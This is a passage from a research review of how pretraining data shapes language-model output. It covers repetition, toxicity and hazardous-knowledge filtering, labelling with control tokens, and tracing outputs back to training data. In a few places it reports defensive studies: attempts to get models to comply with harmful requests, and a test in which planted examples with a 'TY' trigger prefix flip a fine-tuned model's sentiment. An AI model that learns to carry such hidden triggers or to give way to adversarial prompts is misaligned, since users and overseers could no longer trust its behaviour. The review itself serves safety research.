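|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 3.6 | 47.1 | 38.3 | 9.8 |
| FreeLaw (legal text) | 2.8 | 51.7 | 38.8 | 10.2 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 4.5 | 74.0 | 63.4 | 25.2 |

Hiding repeated words cut repetition by 66% to 80%, far more than hiding random words did. This is good evidence that models repeat themselves partly because they have learned to copy from their context. It is weaker evidence about the corpus's role, because the experiment didn't remove any repetition from the corpus.

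Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies worked mainly because they discouraged repeated words. One of these, ScaleGrad, trains models to favour words that have not yet appeared in the text. It cut repetition on Wikitext-103 from 47% to 12%. A version that targeted only repeated words cut it to 18%, but one that targeted the same number of randomly chosen earlier words still cut it to 23%. So targeting repeated words matters, but it doesn't account for most of ScaleGrad's effect.

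The models with ordinary training were 13 to 19 times as repetitive as human text. The mixture argument doesn't predict this, but it also doesn't cover greedy decoding, which produced all the output. Lee and colleagues tested greedy decoding and nucleus sampling on models of several sizes, all trained on the same corpus. With greedy decoding, 59% of outputs from a 126-million-parameter model ended in repetition, compared with 16% from a 530-billion-parameter model. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the rates were 0.6% and 0.1%, so the decoding method changed the rate about a hundredfold at either size. Repetition in the corpus may have a much smaller effect on text sampled at temperature 1.

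Larger models repeat themselves less, up to a point. In Meta's OPT family, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and Li and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive. They also tested the effect of training Llama 2 7B further on each of two sets of instructions and answers. Before this training, 48% of pairs in its output were repeated. This fell to 15% after training on Alpaca, where 5.5% of pairs are repeated, but rose from 48% to 54% after training on reformatted Wikipedia sentences, where 10.3% are repeated. Alpaca's answers also differ from Wikipedia in style and purpose, so repetition in the data may not be the only reason for the different results. Newer base models, including Mistral's Ministral 3 8B (December 2025), still loop at low temperatures.

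Copying from context also helps models predict text. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in human text and found that about half were grammatical, such as pairs containing "the" or "of". About a quarter were tied to the subject, such as the name of a species in an article about it, and the rest were stock phrases like "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from a trained GPT-2, its predictions became noticeably worse only for words tied to the subject.

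Suppressing repetition might make it harder for a model to stay on its subject. On Wikitext-103, hiding repeated words during training raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. In one example with a larger GPT-2, the prompt was about traditional Chinese literary criticism. The ordinary model kept returning to "early modernist poets" of the Ming and Song dynasties. The model trained with repeated words hidden didn't loop, but by its second sentence it had moved on to the memoirs of John W. Campbell, whom it called a Chinese-American author. A single example can't establish a trade-off, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how often either model changed the subject.

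## Filtering and labelling the training data

Developers have tried to reduce harmful output by filtering harmful text out of the corpus before training, using methods that range from lists of banned words to classifiers that judge single tokens. Every filter misses some harmful text and removes some harmless text, and some even raise the harmful share of what remains. Developers can instead keep the harmful text but label it, so that a user can steer the model away from it later.

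### Word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters

One of the crudest filters, used to build C4, dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested this list and six other filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They identified mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and calculated the percentage of these mentions that each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

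| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of hate terms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier (used for Dolma) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (used for the Pile) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
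| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The obscene-word list and two of the three toxicity classifiers removed far more mentions of women than of men. Some of this was probably intended, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not one of the five most common in the samples. But the filtered corpus still has proportionally less text about women, and a model trained on it should write about them slightly less.

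Other removals look like mistakes. The five most frequent matches for the list of hate terms included "married to" and "of white", which must usually be harmless. The table also understates how much a word list removes, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, while C4's makers removed whole pages. On average, 2.6% of mentions were in a sentence with an obscene word. If each sentence independently had a 2.6% chance of containing one, a page of 20 sentences would have a 41% chance of removal. The real figure is lower because obscene words cluster on certain pages, but a long page is still much more likely to be removed than a short one.

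Toxicity classifiers remove less text, but they differ in what they flag as toxic. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, and profanity-check flagged about 90% of the same ones. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of those, so a developer who switched from FastText to profanity-check would keep most of the sentences that FastText removes.

The last two filters in the table keep pages that resemble a trusted source instead of screening for harm directly. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that both kept a larger share of harmful sentences than of sentences overall, contrary to the theory behind these filters that good writing is also safer. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. If 2% of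 sentences were harmful to begin with, the share would rise to about 2.1% after the Wikipedia filter and 2.5% after the OpenWebText filter.

### From whole pages to single tokens

Most toxicity classifiers were trained on short comments and perform poorly on web pages. Mendu and colleagues therefore trained HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that takes inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. For each of their five kinds of harm, it labels a page as safe, topical or toxic. They trained it on 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled using their Topical and Toxic Prompt, since running GPT-4o over a whole corpus would cost far too much.

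HarmFormer reached an F1 of 0.85 for toxic pages, but GPT-4o had labelled the test pages too, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own F1 against human experts was 0.83. HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic, and GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that the experts labelled toxic. If the two models' errors are independent, HarmFormer would catch roughly two-thirds of the pages that an expert would label toxic.

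Its performance also varied greatly by type of harm. F1 was 0.91 for sexual content and 0.88 for self-inflicted harm, but 0.61 for ideological harm and 0.51 for hate and violence. Most of the false alarms were news reports, which GPT-4o had also misclassified. Reading more of the page helped only a little, since the same model limited to 512 tokens scored 0.83.

A larger share of the pages HarmFormer removes would be harmless on a real corpus than in the test, because Mendu and colleagues deliberately left most safe pages out of their data. Suppose 2.1% of pages are toxic, as they found in C4, and the filter catches 81% of those but also flags 2% (an invented figure) of the rest. The toxic pages it removed would make up 1.7% of the corpus, and the harmless ones almost 2%. Mendu and colleagues have not yet trained a language model on data filtered by HarmFormer, so its effect on what models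 write is unknown.

A filter that works on whole pages must either keep a bad sentence or discard the good text around it. An article about hydroponic farming, for example, may mention food poisoning once. Models can learn from such brief mentions. GPT-2 learned some basic French from a corpus of English pages that occasionally contained French phrases.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to stop models from learning medicine without affecting related subjects such as biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at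 least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. This captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just the word "catheter".

They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages, again measured against automatic labels. In one version of the method, the model still sees medical tokens but is not trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them.

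Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made the models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less damage to their predictions of biology papers.

The advantage of token filtering over document filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

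When asked about health, these models sometimes produced the kind of degenerate text that base models write unprompted. One answer about bone cysts ended up repeating the word "bacteria" over and over. So removing a subject from the corpus may cause a model to loop whenever a text turns to that subject, although Rathi and Radford didn't measure how often this happened.

### Filtering out toxic text

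In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) reported the largest early study of how filters affect models. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile. The toxicity filter removed documents whose Perspective API score exceeded a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, depending on the version. The quality filter used a classifier, built by Google for its own models, that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

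Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic documents from the pretraining data made models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions, even after further training on those tasks. Removing low-quality documents improved performance on most tasks but made the models write more toxic text. Removing the least toxic documents helped with some tasks, such as identifying toxic text.

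The effect of the quality filter partly fits the results of Stranisci and Hardmeier, whose quality filters raised the harmful share of the text. Longpre and colleagues also found that books were both high in quality and the most toxic part of the Pile. But overall, the documents their classifier rated high in quality were about as toxic as the others, so a change in the toxic share probably can't explain the whole effect. They measured the models' toxicity only in continuations of prompts, many of them chosen to draw out toxic or biased text. A model trained on better text may follow toxic prompts more closely, as DeepMind's larger models did.

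Perspective API both filtered the training data and scored the output in this study. If it fails to detect some kind of abuse, that abuse would stay in the training data and go uncounted in the output, so the filter would look more effective than it was.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested whether filtering can remove too much harmful text from pretraining data. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these pages. They then gave every model the same assistant training, which included examples of refusals. Finally, they trained each model briefly on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

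| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

A language model made the rewritten pages by turning harmful or sensitive material into something more educational. A page showing a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusal dialogues and moral lessons came from pages scoring 4 or 5.

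Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is weak evidence for this because it is small and could come from chance differences between training runs. Keeping only the safest pages also removes neutral discussion of harmful subjects, which a toxicity filter would ideally leave in. The later improvements are larger but come from adding new text, not from filtering.

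They also tested the base models on harmful requests rewritten as unfinished passages. The standard model continued these harmfully 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained with all their methods. They didn't sample without a prompt, but by the mixture argument, the second model's unprompted text should include some refusal dialogues and moral lessons, because its training data does.

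Timing may matter as well. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), safety data helped most under ordinary sampling when it was added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. Tice and colleagues, however, found that documents about AI systems had more effect near the end. The two studies used different data and tests, so they may not conflict.

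### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better against knowledge than against bad behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. To filter the data, they had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 relevant papers. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so running it took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

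For the main part of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. They repeated a small part of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. For the final stage of training, they filtered one model's data with the word list alone, which removed 9.36% of documents, and another's with both the word list and the classifier, which removed 4.96%. They replaced the documents removed from the second model's data with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had labelled safe, so that the model would still train on plenty of scientific text.

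The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about biology relevant to bioweapons. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, possibly because they had learned general tricks for that format. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their performance on other subjects.

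The effect was also hard to undo. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pretraining had. But when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models used it as well as any other model could.

O'Brien and colleagues note that these results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, and with Li and colleagues' finding that adding 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove later. They suggest that the results differ because models learn knowledge and propensities differently. A model can't reconstruct a precise scientific procedure if it never sees the few documents that describe it, but it can pick up a propensity, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, from almost any text, because that takes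 no special knowledge.

Other results support a narrow version of this conjecture. Filtering clearly reduced toxic propensities at first, both in Longpre and colleagues' models and in the 4chan experiment, but the reduction may not last. When O'Brien and colleagues retested some of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt through further training. Likewise, Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI did not reliably protect models against later training on harmful advice.

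Rathi and Radford suggest that the two cases differ because medical words are almost entirely new to a model after token filtering, so it can easily learn to treat them differently. When they trained their models to refuse health questions, the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. By contrast, the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text, so a filtered model has seen most of them before, though rarely in an abusive context.

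The difference could also be due to how complete the filters were. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and their subject has a distinctive vocabulary. Toxicity does not, and even the best classifiers miss much of it. Rathi and Radford found that adding even a few random errors to their token labels made filtering much less effective. Toxicity might therefore return quickly after filtering because much of it was never removed.

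No one has yet fairly compared how fast models relearn a body of knowledge and a type of abuse after both are filtered out of the training data. Researchers would need to remove both from the same corpus with equally accurate filters, then train on equal amounts of the removed text.

This dispute matters less for unprompted output, since nobody is attacking the model or training it further. If a filter halves the share of toxic documents, then by the mixture argument the model should write half as many toxic samples, whether or not the change would survive later training. But Longpre, Maini, O'Brien, Rathi and their colleagues all tested their models with prompts or questions, so their experiments can't confirm this.

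### Labelling text instead of removing it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared filtering with several alternatives in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, and they sampled from their models without a prompt. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, and scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. In one alternative, called conditional training, they put a special token meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, depending on its score.

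They then drew 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, beginning with the start token and, for the conditional model, the "good" token. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary training and 0.0011 for conditional training, a reduction of more than 90%. Filtering also lowered unprompted toxicity, and scores under both methods kept falling as training went on.

Conditional training did best among the alternatives to ordinary training. Its output was the least toxic, and it also stayed closest to GPT-3, a much stronger model that served as a rough standard for general ability. To measure this, Korbak and colleagues took 4,096 texts x written by GPT-3 and averaged

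log( p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x) )

which is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and is lower when the model gives GPT-3's texts more probability.

The comparison with filtering isn't entirely even, because Korbak and colleagues labelled single sentences but filtered whole documents by their average score. Filtering therefore left toxic sentences inside mostly harmless documents, and some of labelling's advantage may come from working at a finer scale. They also used Detoxify both to label the training data and to score the output, as Longpre and colleagues did with Perspective API.

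The mixture argument helps to explain what labels do. Let g be the share of sentences labelled "good", and let T_good and T_bad be the average toxicity of good and bad sentences. Suppose a perfect model starts with no label. It has to write one itself, and it writes "good" with probability g. The average toxicity of its first sentence is then

g × T_good + (1 − g) × T_bad

which is exactly the average in the corpus. If the user supplies the "good" label, the average drops to T_good. So labelling doesn't make toxic text any rarer in what the model has learned. It gives the user a way to ask for the other kind.

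CTRL's source tokens worked in a similar way, but they lost most of their effect when the model had to continue a sentence from the web. Korbak and colleagues' conditional model remained less toxic than the standard one even when they searched for prompts that would bring out toxic text. One likely reason is that their labels change from sentence to sentence. Good sentences often follow bad ones in the training data, so a toxic prompt is compatible with a good label on the next sentence, whereas it is strong evidence that a document is not from Wikipedia.

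*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), by Prabhumoye and colleagues, describes two ways of writing the label in plain text. MEDA puts the toxicity score before the text, as in "toxicity: 0.1". INST adds a sentence introducing the text as a toxic or non-toxic post. At test time, the user begins the prompt with a score of 0 or the non-toxic introduction. MEDA lowered the probability of toxic output by 54% and INST by 61%, without lowering performance on standard language tasks. Unlike the filtered models in Longpre and colleagues' study, these models also did no worse at detecting bias.

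Maini and colleagues inserted a tag at about 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe ones. While generating text, the program keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half that the tag is most likely to follow. Adding the tag to their other methods lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 20.0% to 8.4%. When they introduced the tag only during assistant training, the rate was around 30%, so the model seems to need the tag during pretraining.

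Labels can also record a document's source instead of its toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo, which puts the address of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The first 90% of training uses addresses and the last 10% uses plain documents, so that the model also works without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

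Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak and colleagues' test, sampling 4,096 sequences from the start token alone and another 4,096 after the Wikipedia address. The address lowered average toxicity in both the standard model and the MeCo model. Toxicity fell further in the MeCo model, to a fraction of the standard model's unprompted level. Ordinary pages presumably contain enough web addresses for even a model with no special training to learn roughly what follows one.

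Other addresses had the expected effects. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia website's address and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. When the researchers replaced every address in training with a random string, the average benchmark score stayed the same. Marking which documents belong together was apparently enough to make training more efficient, even when the markers had no meaning.

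MeCo also differs from conditional training in that Gao and colleagues never trained their model to predict the addresses, so it didn't learn from them how common each website is. The final 10% of training, when documents began without an address, probably strongly influences what the model writes from the start token alone.

Both of these studies set the temperature to 0.7 and nucleus sampling to 0.9 instead of using plain sampling. The differences between models are informative, but we can't tell from the scores whether toxicity in the output matched toxicity in the corpus.

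### What developers report

Few developers describe their filters in enough detail to allow such a comparison on a released model. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that disclosure had declined. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, among others, didn't mention filtering for harm. Google's report on Gemma mentioned rules and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality content, but only in very general terms. Dolma was an exception because both its filters and its data were open to inspection.

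More recently, Beam's developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate text to limit memorisation, filtered out sexual and similar content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data (*Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026). They plan to add filters for individual harms. A filter aimed mainly at sexual content would leave most hateful and ideological material in place. In Mendu and colleagues' audit, sexual content made up less than a quarter of the toxic pages in C4 and FineWeb.

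## Tracing an output back to training documents

Data attribution starts from a model's output and estimates which training documents made the model more likely to write it. Unlike filtering, which relies on a guess about which documents cause harmful output, it could in principle identify harmless-looking documents that no toxicity classifier would flag. Some methods search the corpus for matching text, others estimate how each document changed the model's parameters, and others compare the model's internal activity on different texts.

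### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. The largest model it covers is an assistant with 32 billion parameters, whose training data, including the fine-tuning data, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of this for each query would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there.

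Suppose the whole corpus is "rinse the rice and drain the rice", and a model writes "the rice and beans". In the sorted list, this phrase would fall between "the rice" and "the rice and drain the rice". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. The first shares two words with the model's phrase and the second shares three, so the longest match is "the rice and". Finding a phrase's place in a sorted list takes few steps even when the list is enormous, because each step can rule out half of what remains.

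OLMoTrace repeats this search from every position in the output and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of output, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to distinctive shared words. The main steps take about 4.5 seconds for a 458-token response.

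Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. The model may have learned the phrase from other documents or put it together from shorter pieces. A document can also influence an output without sharing a phrase with it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier work in which the passages that most influenced a model's answer to a factual question didn't always state the fact.

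Small changes in wording can also make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because every renamed variable broke the match.

For unprompted output, text matching is most useful when the model has copied something, such as a page template or a set of social-media links. Only someone with access to Mistral's corpus could use it to determine whether Ministral's homework page was a copy.

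### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one document counted slightly more in training. Let L(d) be the loss on a training document d, and L(q) the loss on an output q. The gradient ∇L(d) lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on d changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters.

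Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss, and we add ε times the loss on d to what training minimises. The minimum then moves by about −εH⁻¹∇L(d), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Multiplying this shift by the slopes in ∇L(q) gives the change in the loss on q. The influence of d on q is the resulting fall in loss per unit of ε:

I(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

A positive value means that extra weight on d would make the output more likely.

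To take a model with only two parameters, let the output have the gradient (2, 1), document A the gradient (3, 0) and document B the gradient (1, 2). Let H have 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that H⁻¹ has 0.1 and 1. The influences are

A: 2 × 0.1 × 3 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.6

B: 2 × 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.2

B scores higher than A only because of H⁻¹. Without it, the scores would be 6 for A and 4 for B. The first parameter's high curvature of 10 means that the rest of the corpus holds it firmly in place, so A's strong push on it has little effect. B mostly pushes on the second parameter, which moves more easily.

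Removing a document from a corpus of N documents corresponds to an ε of −1/N. If the corpus had a billion documents, removing document B would raise the loss on the output by about 2.2 billionths.

Real models don't fit this description exactly, since developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would also have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers often approximate it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and simplifies the curvature within it. Methods that need less compute ignore curvature and compare the gradients directly, which in the example would rank A above B.

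Even the approximations take a lot of computation. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one H100 GPU. At that speed, a single GPU would need about 98 years to score the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus. With a smaller model and other ways of reducing computation, they cut the time to 7.5 hours per billion tokens, or about five years for that corpus.

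Work from 2026 has made larger analyses possible. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it measures the influence of their fine-tuning conversations, not their pretraining corpus. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* uses checkpoints saved during pretraining to measure how data shapes the model in general, not to explain a particular output. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released open-source attribution software designed for pretraining datasets. There still seems to be no influence analysis of a full corpus of several trillion tokens.

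### Comparing internal activity

Representation methods compare a model's internal activity on a training example with its activity on the output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called RepT (representation gradient tracing). It takes the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the response. The state summarises the request, and the gradient indicates how the model's activity would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two into one vector and scores each training example by how closely its vector matches the output's in direction.

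Li and colleagues fine-tuned three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 harmful ones. They then used RepT to look for the training examples behind the models' harmful answers. Between 98% and 100% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for LESS, the best competing gradient method on all three models. In another test, they planted examples in which the prefix "TY" changed the sentiment of the response. RepT found nearly all of them, while the other methods did little better than the 5% expected by chance.

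These tests cover only fine-tuning data, and a method scores well by finding planted examples, whether or not each one changed the output. The harmful examples were also about very different subjects from the ordinary ones, so a method could find them by looking for similar text.

RepT would be hard to apply to unprompted text because web pages aren't divided into prompt and response. Also, when the only prompt is a start token, the model's internal state at that token is the same for every sample, so half of RepT's comparison would be useless.

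### Attribution against simpler methods

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with alternatives that need less computation. Its toxicity test mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data also contained safe replies to toxic requests, such as refusals. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. The attribution scores come from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

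| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe replies to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The classifiers outperformed the attribution methods in both versions, and their scores barely fell when the safe replies were added. The attribution methods often misclassified those replies as unsafe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, plain similarity of internal activity scored 0.99 in the easy version but only 0.59 in the hard one. The 0.99 suggests that RepT's near-perfect scores on planted data don't require an elaborate method.

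DATE-LM's only pretraining task tests how well methods choose useful documents, not how well they trace outputs. Jiao and colleagues used each method to select web pages for a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model. At the later of two stages, average accuracy on seven tests was 49.8% with random pages and 50.3% with either gradient similarity or BM25. A classifier for educational text did best, at 50.6%. It added 7% to the computation required, while gradient similarity multiplied it by eleven.

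Attribution was more useful for tracing facts. The researchers replaced names in the training text to make word matching less effective. For the small Llama model, gradient similarity then placed 58% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 24% for BM25.

One reason for the mistakes on toxicity may be that gradients reflect a text's form more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and JSON. Gradients had an adjusted cosine similarity of about 0.4 for different benchmarks in similar formats, but about zero for the same questions in very different formats. The pattern appeared even in the earliest pretraining checkpoints they tested. They measured gradients only on answers to questions, but if the same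 is true of web pages, a gradient method given an abusive forum post may find other forum posts rather than other abuse.

### IF-Guide

IF-Guide is the closest test of whether attribution finds causes of toxicity that a classifier misses. Coalson and colleagues first applied influence functions in the standard way. They trained Pythia-160M, a small base model, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, ranked the training documents by their influence on toxic text, and retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

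They concluded that whole documents were too coarse a unit and that common words were distorting the scores, so they scored single tokens instead. They took toxic and non-toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the gradients of each group. The score of token j in document i is

Sᵢⱼ = (ḡ_tox − ḡ_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢⱼ

where ḡ_tox and ḡ_safe are the average loss gradients for toxic and non-toxic continuations, and Lᵢⱼ is the loss on that one token. Subtracting ḡ_safe largely cancels the effect of words like "the", which help to predict both kinds of text.

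IF-Guide then chooses which tokens to suppress. It treats the top 1% of scores as high and ranks documents by the number and sum of their high scores, since an isolated high score is often a fluke. It works down this ranking, selecting each high-scoring token and one neighbour on either side, until it has selected 2% of the training tokens.

During training, the model then minimises

− Σ log p(benign tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

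The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second has the opposite sign, so the model learns to give the selected tokens a low probability in their contexts. Coalson and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 1.

They compared this with several other methods, including DPO (a form of preference training) and RAD (which uses a second model during generation to steer away from toxic words). The table gives results for Pythia-1B. The toxicity columns show the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The "implicit toxicity" column uses a different classifier, trained to detect subtler hostility such as stereotyping.

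| Method | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Implicit toxicity, all prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1 | 33.5 | 56.3 | 18.7 |
| Word filtering | 44.8 | 26.0 | 45.5 | 18.5 |
| Classifier filtering | 35.7 | 20.1 | 41.0 | 18.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 43.3 | 17.4 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Steered generation (RAD) | 13.8 | 2.2 | 27.8 | not reported |
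| IF-Guide | 6.5 | 2.9 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than preference training or either filter, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The table compares a penalty with removal alone, so it can't show whether IF-Guide is better at finding the causes of toxicity.

A further experiment on Pythia-410M separates the effect of better identification from that of the penalty. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, so the model isn't trained to predict the selected tokens. This model wrote toxic text for about 26% of prompts, compared with 58% after ordinary training, 33% after classifier filtering and about 9% with the penalty. Most of IF-Guide's advantage over the classifier therefore comes from the penalty, and a fairly small part from better identification.

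Even the drop from 33% to 26% may have another cause, because IF-Guide selected individual tokens while the classifier removed whole training examples. Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens works better than filtering documents even without influence scores. A fairer comparison would use a token-level toxicity classifier that could also select 2% of the tokens. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. They note that IF-Guide has not been shown to work on a corpus other than the one it was developed on, or to beat token classifiers that need little compute once the compute for the influence scores is included.

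The penalty can also reduce toxicity when it is applied to tokens that did not cause it. Coalson and colleagues used their selected OpenWebText tokens to train Pythia-2.8B further, although that model had been pretrained on a different corpus, the Pile. Its probability of toxic output still fell to about an eighth of the original level, so the penalty apparently teaches a model to avoid toxic text in general. When λ was above 1, however, models tended to repeat tokens endlessly.

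*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that attribution can find harmless-looking causes, though it studies fine-tuning data. From a set of 939,343 examples, the researchers removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success of adversarial prompts by up to 22%, and this method worked better than asking a language model to pick out the unsafe examples. The removed data included many failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a toxicity filter would not be expected to flag.

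### Unprompted output and scattered causes

When a model answers a question, researchers can trace the answer while treating the question as given. An unprompted sample has no question to set aside, so its gradient covers everything in the text, including its grammar, layout and subject, most of which has nothing to do with why someone wanted to trace it. The program also draws each token at random, so training documents can explain why a text had a certain probability, but not why it came up in a particular sample.

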